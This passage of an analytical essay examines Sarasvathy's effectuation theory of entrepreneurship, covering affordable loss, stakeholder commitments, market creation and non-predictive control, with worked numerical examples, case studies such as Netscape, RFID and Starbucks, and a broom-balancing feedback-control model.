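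Real options reasoning reduces this problem by letting her buy information. Suppose she first spends $20,000 on a pilot with a 40% chance of going well, and spends the other $80,000 only if it does, with a 50% chance of final success. Her overall chance is still 20%, but her expected spending falls from $100,000 to $52,000. Affordable loss also encourages small steps, but under real options a good pilot is a reason to invest more, while under affordable loss she stops at her limit unless she decides she can bear to lose more. Sarasvathy also cites the strategy scholars Adner and Levinthal, who object that real options theory treats an investment as giving access to a fixed set of opportunities, when a firm can create new ones after it has invested.

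Maximin needs less information than either, but it is much more cautious. If the alternative is a secure job, a founder who follows maximin will always keep the job, because losing $100,000 is worse than losing nothing. Under affordable loss, she treats every loss below the limit as acceptable and can then choose for other reasons. In her note, Sarasvathy uses "min–max" to mean choosing by forecast return among ventures that require the same affordable investment, which is a different rule from maximin.

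The Kelly rule, which the Bell Labs researcher John Kelly published in 1956, makes a gambler's wealth grow as fast as possible over a long series of bets. If the founder has a 20% chance of gaining $9 for each dollar staked, she should stake 0.2 − 0.8/9 of her wealth, or about 11%. The fraction can never exceed the chance of winning, so with a 20% chance she should never stake more than a fifth, however large the prize. Like affordable loss, the Kelly rule prevents ruin by capping the stake. But the Kelly cap depends on the odds and falls to zero when a bet is unfavourable on average. A founder following affordable loss may accept such a bet.

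Dew and colleagues therefore predict that people who use the rule will start more ventures than people who calculate expected returns or real options. They suggest this could help explain why so many people start businesses despite poor average returns. Ordinary loss aversion has the opposite effect. In *Are firms loss averse*, a working paper using data from every US county, Emami Namini and Kapoor estimate that firms weigh losses 8.9 times as heavily as gains when deciding whether to enter a market. A founder who weighed losses this heavily would need a possible gain of more than $3.5 million to risk $100,000 on a 20% chance of success, compared with $400,000 for a founder who weighed losses and gains equally. The affordable-loss rule can increase entry only if people give a loss less weight once they have accepted it in advance.

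### One large attempt or ten small ones

Suppose a founder is prepared to lose $100,000 in total. She can make one $100,000 attempt with a 20% chance of success, or ten $10,000 attempts with a 10% chance each. Each small attempt is less likely to succeed, as one would expect with less money.

If the ten attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, more than three times the chance of the single large attempt. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance is 10%, half that of the large attempt.

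A real founder's attempts will usually fall between these extremes, since she brings the same abilities and contacts to each. Suppose one founder in five has a 50% chance of success at every attempt and the other four have none. The average chance per attempt is still 10%, but the chance that a randomly chosen founder succeeds at least once in ten attempts is now 0.2 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰), or about 20%, so the small attempts have lost their advantage.

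In the imaginary case, a founder's average chance of success falls from 10% to under 6% after one failure, but the repeat founders studied by Gompers and colleagues did no worse after a failure than first-time founders. This suggests a weaker link between attempts than in the imaginary case. However, venture capitalists had chosen which failed founders to back again, so the link might be stronger for small self-funded attempts.

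The founder also needs enough time for several attempts. Two independent small attempts give her a 19% chance of at least one success, slightly less than the large attempt, and three give her 27%. Sarasvathy's prize lecture puts a working life at 80,000 hours, or 40 years of full-time work. If each attempt takes two years, ten attempts take half her working life.

Ten independent small attempts are more likely than the large one to produce at least one success even if the chance of each is well below 10%, as long as it stays above about 2.2%. Ten attempts at 10% produce one success on average, whether or not they are linked, while the large attempt produces 0.2. The small attempts therefore earn more on average only if a small success is worth more than a fifth of a large one.

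Sarasvathy claims that effectual founders can improve their chances over several ventures without improving the chances of any one. She is therefore right, but only if the attempts do not depend too heavily on the same cause, the founder can make at least about three, and small stakes do not weaken each attempt too much. Dew and colleagues describe a similar trade-off, in which too little capital may make a firm more likely to fail but its founder less likely to be ruined.

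### Objections to the rule

Affordable loss does not rank projects that cost the same. Dew and colleagues reply that founders can choose the project that matters most to them for reasons other than money, and Sarasvathy adds that they can see which one attracts partners. People do seem to have preferences among their own ideas. In *Getting to the one*, Clark, Tietz and Kumar showed 122 potential entrepreneurs their own venture ideas in random order, and 113 chose to rearrange the list. But if a founder cares equally about two projects and has good evidence that one would earn far more, she would be foolish to ignore that evidence. Dew and colleagues in effect accept this, since they recommend teaching affordable loss alongside expected value.

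Small losses can also add up. Suppose a $10,000 attempt has a 10% chance of bringing back $50,000. It loses $5,000 on average, so a founder who makes ten such attempts loses $50,000 on average, even though she could afford each one. Limiting her total loss across all ventures, as well as her loss on each, protects her from ruin. But it doesn't improve the average return, so she still needs some reason to think the attempts are worth their cost.

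A harder problem is that the founder must estimate the largest possible loss. This requires some prediction, although Sarasvathy writes that founders who use the rule "do not need to depend on any predictions" because they only need to know their own finances and what they are willing to lose. The employee in her example predicts that he will find another job after two years, and his worst case of losing $250,000 leaves out two years' salary. If he earned $125,000 a year, including that salary would double the loss. Lawsuits, unpaid suppliers and personal guarantees on loans can also cost founders more than they meant to invest.

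One of Martina's cases shows how this can happen. A graphic designer who wanted to make an iPad game could not find out what development should cost, so he found it very hard to decide how much to invest. The game came out in 2011 and did poorly. He then hired a second developer, who agreed to a reduced price, because he wanted to finish the game and be proud of it. The reduced price fits the rule, but spending more after a disappointing result also looks like escalation of commitment.

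A founder can often set her maximum loss instead of predicting it. She can form a limited company, refuse to guarantee its debts, and pay for one fixed piece of work at a time. These steps make the loss much easier to estimate than demand for a product that does not yet exist, though she still needs some knowledge of contracts and prices.

Some projects, however, cannot start small. A half-built parcel network is of little use to customers, and a new drug needs years of expensive trials before anyone can sell it. In *Affordable Loss in Entrepreneurial Internationalisation*, Ketolainen, Nummela and Kalinic (2016) studied Finnish biotechnology firms and found that affordable loss suited short-term operating decisions better than long-term ones. Dew and colleagues acknowledge that founders who invest cautiously may miss the largest successes in fast-growing markets where firms need a lot of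 money quickly. They suggest that such ventures may need investors who do rely on forecasts. Founders can also divide the cost among partners, each of whom risks only what they can afford to lose.

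## How can partners' commitments take the place of a market forecast?

When partners share the cost of a venture, they can also help decide what it should be. If a shopkeeper pays in advance for a product that does not exist yet, the founder gains money and a customer without estimating how many shopkeepers would want it. Sarasvathy argues that founders can build a venture, and sometimes a market, from a series of such stakeholder commitments. A stakeholder here is anyone who commits something of value to the venture before knowing how it will turn out, such as a customer, supplier or investor.

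### The effectual cycle

Sarasvathy and Dew (2005), in *New market creation through transformation*, describe the process as a cycle:

1. The founder takes stock of her means.
2. She works out what she could do with these means at a cost she can afford to lose.
3. She talks about it to people she knows or happens to meet.
4. Some of them commit money, orders, equipment or time, and in return they get a say in what the venture will make.
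5. Each commitment adds to the venture's means and narrows its goals. The founder then starts again from step 1.

A cook who knows a grocer, for example, might make dishes for his deli counter. The counter would bring her customers she could not reach alone, but she would have to cook food that keeps for a day behind glass. If she had known someone in the media instead, she might have made cookery videos. In the effectual cycle, the opportunity depends on who joins, whereas a founder who reasons causally picks the opportunity first and then looks for the partners it requires.

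Partners select themselves by committing something to the venture, so the founder doesn't draw up a list of ideal ones. They need not share her reasons. Sarasvathy and Dew compare them to legislators who disagree about the principle of a bill but can agree on particular clauses.

### Why a binding commitment reduces the need to predict

Sarasvathy and Dew explain the fourth step with a thought experiment. An entrepreneur wants to sell a customer 1,000 green widgets at $100 each. The customer says he would gladly buy them if they were blue. Changing the colour would cost her $10,000, and she can't tell whether he means it.

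She could look for other customers first and, if she found none, ask him to sign a contract that penalises him for backing out. A stranger would probably refuse, since neither of them can yet say exactly what she will deliver. She could also spend the $10,000 herself and hope that he buys. In the solution that Sarasvathy and Dew call strongly effectual, she asks him to pay the $10,000 in advance and offers him the widgets at $80 each, so that he pays $90,000 in total instead of $100,000. He might reply that he would rather have a share of the future returns than a discount, and the two would then become partners in a blue widget.

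Sarasvathy and Dew say this offer separates customers from non-customers without anyone having to predict who will buy. If he refuses, she has lost nothing. But she will also turn away some genuine customers who cannot or will not pay in advance. Sarasvathy and Dew accept this because they think it worse to let people who will never buy decide what the product should be.

How much this costs her depends on numbers she may not know. Suppose each widget costs $50 to make, and let *p* be the chance that the customer is genuine, meaning that he would buy blue ones. If she pays for the change herself, she gains $40,000 if he buys and loses $10,000 if he doesn't, so she can expect 50,000*p* − 10,000 dollars. If she asks him to pay, and every genuine customer would agree, she can expect 30,000*p* dollars. Asking is better whenever *p* is below one half. If only half of the genuine customers would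 agree, asking is better only when *p* is below about 29%. Asking for a commitment protects her from a loss whatever *p* is, but it is not always more profitable.

Commitments can also shift the need to forecast from one person to another. Suppose a fashion designer signs contracts with distributors before she designs a collection, and they promise to buy a minimum quantity. She no longer needs to predict whether they will buy, and she can ask them what to design. The distributors still have to judge what shoppers will want, but they probably know more about this than she does, and each of them risks only part of the total. But if the contracts let them return unsold clothes, the designer takes on the risk again and needs a forecast.

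The hardest part of the argument to accept is that the entrepreneur should commit to this customer without first looking for a better one. Somebody else might have paid $120 for the green widgets unchanged, which would have earned her $40,000 more. Sarasvathy and Dew reply that she can calculate what she would lose by turning down the customer in front of her, but not what she would lose by missing one she can only imagine. They conclude that the first loss always outweighs the second. This does not follow, because a loss that nobody can calculate may still be large. It is easier to defend their more modest claim that she should not ignore the other customer if she has good reason to believe he exists, and that she and her partner can renegotiate if he turns up later. Renegotiating gets harder, though, as more people join.

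### How a network of partners can become a market

Sarasvathy and Dew divide a market into demand, supply and institutions. The market for Coca-Cola, for instance, consists of people who will pay for the drink, companies that can make it for that price, and the distribution systems and food regulations that get it safely to them. The founder of a new market may have none of these. In Sarasvathy and Dew's model, the founder and her partners assemble them one commitment at a time. A customer who invests becomes part of the demand, a supplier who joins becomes part of the supply, and a standard or sales channel they agree on becomes one of the institutions.

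At first, almost everything about the product is negotiable. Each new partner fixes some part of it, and large, irreversible investments, such as those in research, fix more than others. Eventually newcomers must accept the product largely as it is or stay out. Their refusals then help the partners identify rival products or features that still need changing. The partners can keep recruiting, investigate the alternatives, or decide that the market has formed and start competing in it with ordinary plans and forecasts. Commitments therefore replace market forecasts only for a time. Sarasvathy and Dew leave it to later research to explain how the shift to forecasting happens in particular markets.

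Their main example is Netscape, the company that commercialised the web browser. Early in 1994, a colleague showed Jim Clark, the founder of the computer maker Silicon Graphics, a browser called Mosaic. Clark knew almost nothing about the internet, but he emailed Marc Andreessen, who had written the program. They considered interactive television and an online games network for Nintendo machines, and Clark offered to fund whatever Andreessen came up with. They settled on rebuilding Mosaic partly because Andreessen wanted to work with his former colleagues and feared that other companies would hire them. The two men committed to working together before they chose a product, which fits the model. But Clark had also judged that Andreessen was exceptionally able, which is a kind of prediction, and he could afford to lose the money if he was wrong.

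Sarasvathy and Dew call their model an existence proof, meaning that it shows one way a market could arise but does not guarantee that one will. It also does not show how often markets arise this way. Sarasvathy and Dew cite a literature of almost 4,000 studies on how innovations spread as evidence that most new markets are unpredictable and slow to form. That explains why a founder might want an alternative to forecasting, but it does not show that commitments are the usual alternative.

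Marketing scholars study a broader activity, market shaping, in which companies change what people buy, who takes part in the market or what rules they follow. In 2000, Jaworski, Kohli and Sahay distinguished between companies that respond to a market as it is and companies that change its structure or the behaviour of the people in it. Companies that shape markets may still rely on forecasts. A large manufacturer, for example, may press for a new technical standard because it predicts that the standard will favour its products.

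It is also hard to tell afterwards whether a founder created a market or found one. Dew and colleagues give the example of 1-800-AUTOPSY, a company Vidal Herrera started in 1988 to perform autopsies on request. It was not obvious that demand existed before he began. But now that the company has customers, anyone can say that those customers had always wanted the service and that Herrera was the first to notice.

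### Radio-frequency tags

Sarasvathy and Dew built their model from Sarasvathy's recordings of the 27 founders and Dew's history of radio-frequency identification (RFID). An RFID tag identifies an object by radio, without anyone having to point a scanner at it. Early RFID developed without an overall plan. PolyGAIT's *Social Implications* recounts that inventors and entrepreneurs developed systems for particular uses, and that most of these systems could not work with one another.

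In the late 1990s, Kevin Ashton of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble wanted tags that would alert the company when its products were out of stock. According to RFID Journal's *RFID Special Achievement Award*, he began looking into the technology in his own time and found two engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Sanjay Sarma and David Brock, who were working on cheap tags linked to internet databases. At a conference in Antwerp he met Alan Haberman, who was looking for a successor to the bar code for the Uniform Code Council, which then oversaw bar codes. Ashton introduced him to the engineers. Within a few months, the council, Procter & Gamble and the razor company Gillette had put up money for research.

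The result was the Auto-ID Center, which opened at MIT in October 1999. Ashton told DC Velocity, a logistics magazine, that a consortium gave supply-chain partners a neutral place to agree on a single system. Procter & Gamble lent him to MIT for four years and kept paying his salary. Coca-Cola, Unilever, Wal-Mart and others then joined. RFID Journal's *Kevin Ashton May Change the World* reports about 50 sponsors, each paying up to $300,000. *How Inexpensive RFID Is Revolutionizing the Supply Chain* (Sarma, 2012) reports that by 2003, engineers from more than 100 companies were helping to design and test the system.

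The case fits the model in several ways. Ashton started with an employer, an interest and some chance acquaintances. The sponsors were likely users of the tags, so by joining they supplied some of the future demand as well as money. By agreeing on a common code, they also created an institution that the earlier systems had lacked. None of them had to risk their company on a forecast, since even $300,000 was a small sum for Wal-Mart.

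But the centre started with a definite goal, very cheap tags that everyone could read, and recruited sponsors to achieve it, which looks causal. The commitments did not guarantee the size of the market either. Sarma expected producers to make about 2.5 billion tags in 2012, roughly one for every three people in the world. This was a large new business, but the tags had not replaced bar codes on ordinary groceries.

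### Putting surprises to use

A commitment reduces the uncertainty about one partner, but it does not prevent power cuts, new laws or products that behave oddly. The lemonade principle is meant for such events. Someone carrying out a fixed plan will usually treat a surprise as an obstacle, but a founder whose goals are still open can treat it as a change in her means, ask what she can now do that she could not do before, and repeat the cycle. Sarasvathy suggests that dealing with surprises together can also strengthen the bond between partners.

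*Without judgment* (Sarasvathy and Dew, 2011) describes the origin of the wearable pacemaker. On 31 October 1957, a blackout in Minnesota killed a young heart patient whose pacemaker ran on mains electricity. The surgeon asked Earl Bakken, an engineer he had worked with before, whether he could solve the problem. Bakken adapted a metronome circuit from a magazine and within weeks delivered a wearable, battery-powered pacemaker. The next day, he was astonished to find it already attached to a patient. His company, Medtronic, went on to develop implantable pacemakers, though it nearly went bankrupt along the way.

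In their second example, a scientist at 3M accidentally made a weak glue in 1968. Six years later, a colleague used it to keep bookmarks in his hymn book, and this became the Post-it note. The notes failed when 3M launched them in 1977. The company then ran an ordinary market test, which helped show that the product would sell: it handed out large numbers of free samples in Boise, Idaho, and 90% of the people who tried them said they would buy them.

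Both stories are memorable because the surprises turned out well. Most failed glues presumably led to nothing, and nobody writes about them. Sarasvathy and Dew concede in their 2005 paper that an outside shock, or the departure of an important partner, can destroy the whole network. The principle is most useful when a founder has enough money and goodwill left to try something else, which is one reason to keep losses affordable.

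### Starbucks and its imagined histories

In *Designing Organizations that Design Environments*, Sarasvathy, Dew and colleagues use the coffee company Starbucks to compare effectual reasoning with the alternatives. Three partners opened the original shop in Seattle in 1971 because they wanted good coffee themselves. They sold roasted beans, tea and spices, but no coffee by the cup.

Howard Schultz, an executive at a firm that supplied the shop with housewares, later left the firm to work at the shop. He wanted to open Italian-style coffee bars. The market looked discouraging, because American coffee drinking had fallen from 3.1 cups a day per person in 1963 to fewer than two by the mid-1980s. The shop's owners declined to convert their business, but they gave him advice and seed money to start his own, called Il Giornale. He asked 242 people to invest, and 217 refused.

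Customers then helped change the design. They disliked the nonstop opera, wanted chairs and could not read a menu mostly in Italian. Schultz varied the music and added chairs, but he refused to sell artificially flavoured coffee, even though the market for it was growing fast. In 1987 he bought Starbucks for $4 million and merged the two businesses into a company with nine outlets.

Sarasvathy and colleagues take this purchase as their starting point and imagine four ways in which the company might have developed:

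- *Predictive.* Forecasters expected the American market for gourmet coffee to grow from $400 million in 1987 to $1 billion by 1994, or about 14% a year. Starbucks builds shops and systems to match. It does better than the other versions if the forecast is right, but a health scare or a fashion for Korean tea could ruin it.
- *Adaptive.* Most Americans buy instant coffee or cheap ground coffee in cans. Starbucks gives them a better instant coffee in supermarkets, and the market for coffee bars may never develop.
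- *Visionary.* Starbucks sells only dark-roasted European coffee in shops that it runs itself. It has no iced drinks with Pepsi, no ice cream, no airport outlets and no flavoured syrup. Its regular customers may be happier, but the brand is probably worth much less.
- *Effectual.* Starbucks asks what else it can do with its roasting plant, its mail-order catalogue, its staff and anyone who wants to work with it. It might sell coffee liqueur, Italian kitchenware or music, or become a chain of bars.

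Sarasvathy and colleagues conclude that the real Starbucks combined all four. Schultz relied on partners and listened to customers, but he also had a strong vision and a hundred-page business plan that called for 125 shops within five years. Starbucks later also sold coffee liqueur, pottery and CDs.

The imagined histories show how different rules would lead one company to different products. They are not evidence that the effectual rule works better, because supporters of the theory wrote them and decided how each would end. These writers assumed, for instance, that none of the effectual company's failed experiments would be large enough to threaten it. They also assumed that the visionary company couldn't reconsider syrup, though the real Schultz was a visionary and changed his mind about opera.

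Starbucks, like the 27 founders, succeeded, so its real history can show that Schultz's approach could work but not how often it fails. Sarasvathy and colleagues write that if Schultz had failed, people would be tempted to call the same actions reckless, stubborn and foolish. The case also does not show that he created the market alone. Gourmet coffee was already a $400 million business when he bought Starbucks, and Alfred Peet, a Dutch coffee connoisseur, had been selling speciality coffee since 1966.

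### Do effectual founders trust people too much?

A founder who accepts any partner who comes forward may accept the wrong one. Goel and Karri argued in 2006 that effectual founders tend to trust partners more than is justified. Sarasvathy and Dew replied in 2008 that effectual reasoning doesn't require the founder to assume that anyone is trustworthy.

The reply builds on their earlier work in *Effectual Networks* (2003), which proposed advance commitments as a middle way between assuming that people are trustworthy and assuming that they are opportunists. Their 2005 paper argues that a founder often cannot predict her partners' motives, or even her own, and should therefore rely on what they actually put in. Having to contribute something to join deters free riders. Opportunists can also make money more easily elsewhere than in a market that may never exist.

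*Accounting for the future* (2016) adds a psychological argument based on what Herbert Simon called docility, the tendency to rely on advice, persuasion and information from other people. If everyone is persuadable to some degree, a founder doesn't need to find unusually generous partners, because she and her potential partners can influence one another as they negotiate.

The reply works well for the widget customer, who pays before the entrepreneur does any work, but less well when the founder has to act first. If she designs a whole collection for a distributor who can cancel, she is trusting him not to. A partner with a share in the company can also cause trouble later, when there is more to fight over. Sarasvathy and Dew admit that people who cooperate at the beginning may behave opportunistically once the market becomes predictable. Careful contracts would help, but they are hardest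 to write at the start, when nobody knows what the product will be. Goel and Karri's warning therefore still applies to founders who treat a friendly conversation as a commitment.

### Who can obtain commitments, and who bears the losses?

Kitching and Rouse (2020) object that the theory neglects the social structures and powers that limit what founders can do. Some of the theory's own examples support them. After Milton Hershey's first two sweet businesses failed, his wealthy uncles refused to lend him more money, but an aunt offered security for a bank loan. A founder without such a relative might have had to stop. Bakken's pacemaker reached a patient overnight partly because American regulators did not begin to oversee medical devices until 1976. Ashton could help start a new standard because he worked for one of the companies that would use it.

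Sarasvathy and Dew write that founders always begin with existing institutions and adapt them, and they accept that outside events can defeat a venture. But the advice to start with "whom I know" takes a founder's contacts as given, without explaining why one person knows investors and another does not, or why a bank listens to one and not the other. Kitching and Rouse are right that this omission matters if the theory is meant to explain which ventures come into existence. It matters less if the theory is only advice, since a founder with few contacts still has to start with the ones she has.

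Commitments can also shift losses onto people who misjudge them. *Accounting for the future* describes how the founders of Ben & Jerry's paid plumbers and pianists with coupons for free ice cream. A plumber who accepted coupons was in effect lending to the shop, and if it had closed, he would have worked for nothing. Each partner is supposed to risk only what he can afford to lose, but he judges that from what an enthusiastic founder tells him, and he may have made similar promises to several other ventures. Dividing a $100,000 loss among ten partners makes it easier for each to bear but does not reduce the total. The founder therefore owes her partners a frank account of how much they could lose, even if she offers no forecast of how well the venture might do.

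Rivals cause a different problem because they may be shaping the same market. Sarasvathy tells founders not to worry about potential competitors while committed partners are covering the next step, which is reasonable when that step is small. But a founder can't tell from a partner's commitment how many partners a competitor has signed. Santos and Eisenhardt (2009) followed five young firms in emerging markets and described how successful founders tried to dominate those markets, partly by forming alliances with established companies and buying rivals. A founder who ignored such moves could find that the distributors she needed had already committed to someone else.

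Netscape itself is an example. Clark and Andreessen did as much as anyone to create a market for web browsers, but Microsoft then included its own browser free with Windows, and within a few years most people used Microsoft's instead.

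## Can you control what you cannot predict?

Effectual reasoning can replace forecasting only where founders and their partners can influence the things that matter to them. Netscape's founders had money, programmers and customers, but no control over what Microsoft put into Windows. Sarasvathy calls the effectual approach non-predictive control, which means securing an outcome through things one can already influence, without first forecasting what would otherwise happen. Engineers have long controlled machines in a similar way, often without forecasting far ahead, but they still need to know roughly what their own actions will do.

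### The argument, premise by premise

On the conventional view, people can control the future only as far as they can predict it. Sarasvathy argues that expert founders learn the reverse: as far as they can work with things they already control, they don't need to predict. Her argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. When a market is new, nobody can reliably forecast what it will become.
2. A founder still controls some things, such as how she uses her skills, what she spends and which offers she accepts.
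3. Other people can commit things that they control, so she need not predict what they would otherwise have done.
4. What she and her partners control is enough to produce an outcome they consider worth having.
5. They can therefore produce such an outcome without forecasting the market.

If we assume for now that new markets are unpredictable, the argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. A founder may control her kitchen, her savings and three signed orders and still fail for reasons outside her control, so the premise holds for some ventures but not others, as Sarasvathy accepts.

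The conclusion is also more modest than some of Sarasvathy's own statements. In *Lean Hypotheses and Effectual Commitments*, she writes that when control is the strategy, "prediction is unnecessary and irrelevant". This could mean that founders can do without market forecasts or without predictions of any kind, but the argument supports only the claim about market forecasts.

### The prediction-control space

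In *What to do next?* (2006), a review of research on business strategy, Robert Wiltbank, Dew, Read and Sarasvathy treated prediction and control as separate dimensions, so that a strategy can rely heavily on either, both or neither. The four combinations form the prediction-control space. Sarasvathy later renamed two of them, and the initials of the current names spell CAVE. The four imagined histories of Starbucks follow the same division.

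| Strategy | Emphasis on prediction | Emphasis on control | What the founder does | What she asks other people for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | High | Low | Studies the market and prepares for the future she expects | Market data and forecasts |
| Adaptive | Low | Low | Reacts quickly to whatever happens | Advice, feedback and help |
| Visionary | High | High | Pursues a clear picture of the future | Resources for her plan |
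| Effectual | Low | High | Works with what she and her partners control | Commitments that may change the plan |

The last column comes from Sarasvathy's prize lecture, which sorts founders' requests by the same two dimensions. An investor pitch is visionary, because the founder already knows what she wants and from whom. An effectual request is more open, and the answer may change what she is trying to build.

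Founders following any of the four strategies want some control over their results. The vertical and horizontal positions describe how they try to get it. These positions depend on what the founder believes she can predict and control, and she can be wrong about either. Expert founders treat doubtful cases as unpredictable. Sarasvathy compares this rule to the presumption of innocence, by which a court decides in advance which mistake it would rather make. One founder told her that he would soon find out if a market was predictable after all, and that smarter people with more money would probably enter it anyway.

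Sarasvathy gives no matching rule for founders who are unsure whether they can control a market. They arguably need that rule more than the one about prediction, because wrongly thinking a market is unpredictable may waste an opportunity, but a founder who wrongly thinks she controls it may be ruined by an event she didn't prepare for.

### The umbrella

Sarasvathy's usual illustration is an umbrella. A walker who wants to stay dry can use the weather forecast to decide whether to go out, or she can ignore the forecast and carry an umbrella every day.

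The example is persuasive because carrying an umbrella is little trouble. Suppose a soaking would cost her $50 in ruined clothes, the inconvenience of carrying the umbrella for a day is as bad as losing $1, and the chance of rain is 30%. She loses an average of $15 a day if she never carries it and $1 a day if she always does. With a perfect forecast she would carry it only on wet days and lose an average of 30 cents a day, so the forecast is worth just 70 cents a day to her.

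Now suppose the umbrella is so heavy that carrying it costs her $20. Without a forecast, she should leave it at home, which costs her $15 on average. With a perfect forecast, she would carry it only on wet days, and her average cost would fall to $6, so the forecast is worth $9. Even an excellent forecast is nearly worthless when control is cheap, but it becomes valuable when control is expensive.

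She cannot ignore the weather completely either. At $1 a day, carrying the umbrella is worthwhile only if the chance of rain exceeds 2%, so she has to know that she doesn't live in a desert. This is much easier than predicting tomorrow's weather, but it still means judging how likely rain is.

The walker also relies on the umbrella to keep the rain off. Sarasvathy replies to this objection by citing the umbrella's many other uses, but the walker still relies on it for this one. She adds that a founder may have incomplete or wrong beliefs about what her means can do and can still act on them.

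This explains how someone can act without a reliable prediction, but not how she can control the result. A walker who held a walking stick over her head in the rain would be acting, but she would still get wet. To stay dry on purpose, she has to predict correctly what an umbrella will do, which is a different kind of prediction from a weather forecast.

### Unconditional forecasts and conditional predictions

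An unconditional forecast, such as "It will rain this afternoon," states what will happen. A conditional prediction, such as "If I hold this umbrella over my head, I will stay dry," states what will follow if somebody takes a given action. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the probability of an outcome *Y* as *P*(*Y*), and its probability if somebody takes action *a* as *P*(*Y* | do(*a*)). The "do" distinguishes taking an action from seeing it taken. For example, a street full of open umbrellas is good evidence of rain, even though opening an umbrella does not make it rain.

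A founder who estimates that her city will buy 100,000 Indian lunches next year is making an unconditional forecast. She makes a conditional prediction when she expects to sell at least ten lunches if she takes twenty to a friend's office on Thursday. The second is easier because it concerns a few people on one day, and her own action has a large effect on the result. She can also check it for the price of twenty lunches.

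Some conditional predictions are as hard as any market forecast. "If I open fifty restaurants, the chain will be profitable in ten years" is one example, because so much else could affect the outcome. Effectual founders therefore rely on conditional predictions about the near future that they can check cheaply.

Sarasvathy comes close to accepting this. She writes that knowledge of the past and present, including scientific knowledge accepted because it predicted correctly, remains useful to people making something new. She distrusts predictions about what people will be able to do with that knowledge and how others will react. A founder may therefore rely on the fact that umbrellas repel water, but not on an estimate of how many people will want a new kind of umbrella.

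Her distrust extends to what people expect of themselves. One of the 27 founders told her not to believe anybody who predicts the future, even about what they will do or want. A founder with a binding commitment still has to expect that the customer will keep it, and this expectation is safer the more the customer has already handed over. Before Yahoo bought Viaweb, Paul Graham talked to perhaps nine or ten possible buyers, and after something went wrong every time, he concluded that there is no deal until the money is in the bank.

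In a larger example, from the COVID-19 pandemic, Sarasvathy describes developing the vaccines as predictive control and getting people to take them as non-predictive control, because that involved persuasion, regulation, bargaining and local improvisation. Officials could do this work without forecasting how many people would eventually accept a vaccine. But whoever opened a clinic in a supermarket presumably expected it to bring in some people who would not have gone to a hospital. Officials could make that prediction one clinic at a time and drop the idea if nobody came.

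### A small model of control without forecasts

Balancing a broom upright on one's palm is a good example of controlling something unpredictable. Nobody can say which way the broom will be leaning in a minute, yet many people can keep it up. Let *x* be the distance in millimetres between the top of the broom and the point where it would be perfectly upright. In a simplified model,

*x*(next) = 2*x* + *u* + noise.

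If the hand stays still, the broom's lean doubles at every step. The correction *u* is the effect of moving the hand, and the noise is a random push of up to 1 mm either way.

Suppose nobody corrects the broom, so *u* is zero. An error of 1 mm in measuring its position grows to 2 mm after one step, 4 mm after two and 1,024 mm after ten. Halving the measurement error would delay this growth by only one step. Even with a perfect measurement, the forecast could be off by as much as 1,023 mm at the tenth step, because the effect of each random push also doubles with every step.

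Suppose the person holding the broom looks at it before each step and sets *u* = −2*x*. The correction cancels the doubling, which leaves *x*(next) = noise. The top of the broom is then never more than 1 mm from upright, however many steps she takes. She controls the broom without forecasting more than one step ahead.

Her control also makes the distant future predictable. An observer who knows she will keep correcting can predict that the broom will be within 1 mm of upright in an hour. Sarasvathy similarly says that founders may make the future predictable by treating it as unpredictable and shaping it.

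#### How accurate must she be?

The rule *u* = −2*x* depends on the lean doubling. If she does not know this and guesses a growth factor of *g*, she sets *u* = −*gx*, and the next position is (2 − *g*)*x* plus the noise. The broom stays up as long as *g* is strictly between 1 and 3.

| Her guess *g* | Part of the lean that remains after each correction | How far from upright the broom can get in the long run |
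|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 1 mm |
| 1.5 or 2.5 | One half | 2 mm |
| 1.1 or 2.9 | Nine tenths | 10 mm |
| 1 or 3 | All of it | No limit, because the noise accumulates |
| 0.5 or 3.5 | One and a half times as much | No limit, because the lean itself grows |

A guess that is wrong by a quarter therefore does little harm, because she sees the result and corrects again. An error of this size would ruin any forecast made at the start and left uncorrected for ten steps. But she has to know which way to move her hand. If she moves it the wrong way and sets *u* = 2*x*, the lean quadruples at every step, and the broom falls sooner than if she had done nothing.

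#### Late information

The broom-holder also needs to see the broom in time. Suppose she sees each position one step late. If she only corrects in proportion to the old position, the broom will eventually fall, however strongly or weakly she pushes. To save it, she has to make a short prediction, working out where the broom should be now from where it was and how she has moved since. This keeps the broom within 3 mm of upright.

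Each extra step of delay roughly doubles the distance. With a delay of ten steps, even perfect calculation can only guarantee that the top of the broom stays within 2,047 mm, which is useless. Slow feedback therefore brings back the need to forecast. A caterer learns by the afternoon whether people liked lunch, but a company developing a drug may wait years to find out whether it works.

#### Limited strength

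So far the correction could be as large as necessary, but suppose *u* cannot exceed 10 mm in either direction, and leave out the noise. If the broom starts 9 mm from upright, full corrections bring it to 8 mm, then 6, then 2, and she can then straighten it. If it starts 2 mm farther out, at 11 mm, the same corrections leave it at 12 mm, then 14, 18 and 26, and she cannot recover it.

If she cannot push harder than *U*, she loses control once *x* exceeds *U*, because the lean then grows by more than she can remove. Random pushes reduce that limit, so if they can reach 1 mm and *U* is 10 mm, she is safe only within 9 mm of upright. If the random pushes have no upper limit, one will eventually be large enough to make her lose control.

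This is the problem with assuming that founders and partners control enough. When Microsoft included a browser with Windows, the effect was too large for Netscape to correct. Partners can raise *U* by contributing money and customers, but a founder who believes her *U* is 20 when it is 10 will let problems grow until she can't fix them.

#### Two people holding the broom

A second person trying to help can also make things worse. If two people both see the lean and each apply the full correction of −2*x*, the next position is 2*x* − 4*x*, or −2*x*. The broom swings to the other side and the lean doubles, just as it would if nobody had touched it. Either person would have succeeded alone, and they would succeed together if they agreed to each make half the correction.

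Founders who try to shape the same market can interfere with one another in the same way. Two caterers who notice the same shortage of lunches at an office may both double their deliveries and throw most of the food away. This is another reason for partners to agree on what each will do, and a reason not to ignore competitors.

### What engineers and physicists have found

The broom model is a simple case of feedback control, in which a controller measures a result and uses its difference from a target to decide the next action. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast. James Watt's governor, which he fitted to steam engines in the late 1780s, reduced the steam when an engine ran too fast and increased it when the engine slowed down, without any forecast of how much work the engine would have to do. Governors could also make an engine's speed swing back and forth,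 a problem that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell analysed in 1868.

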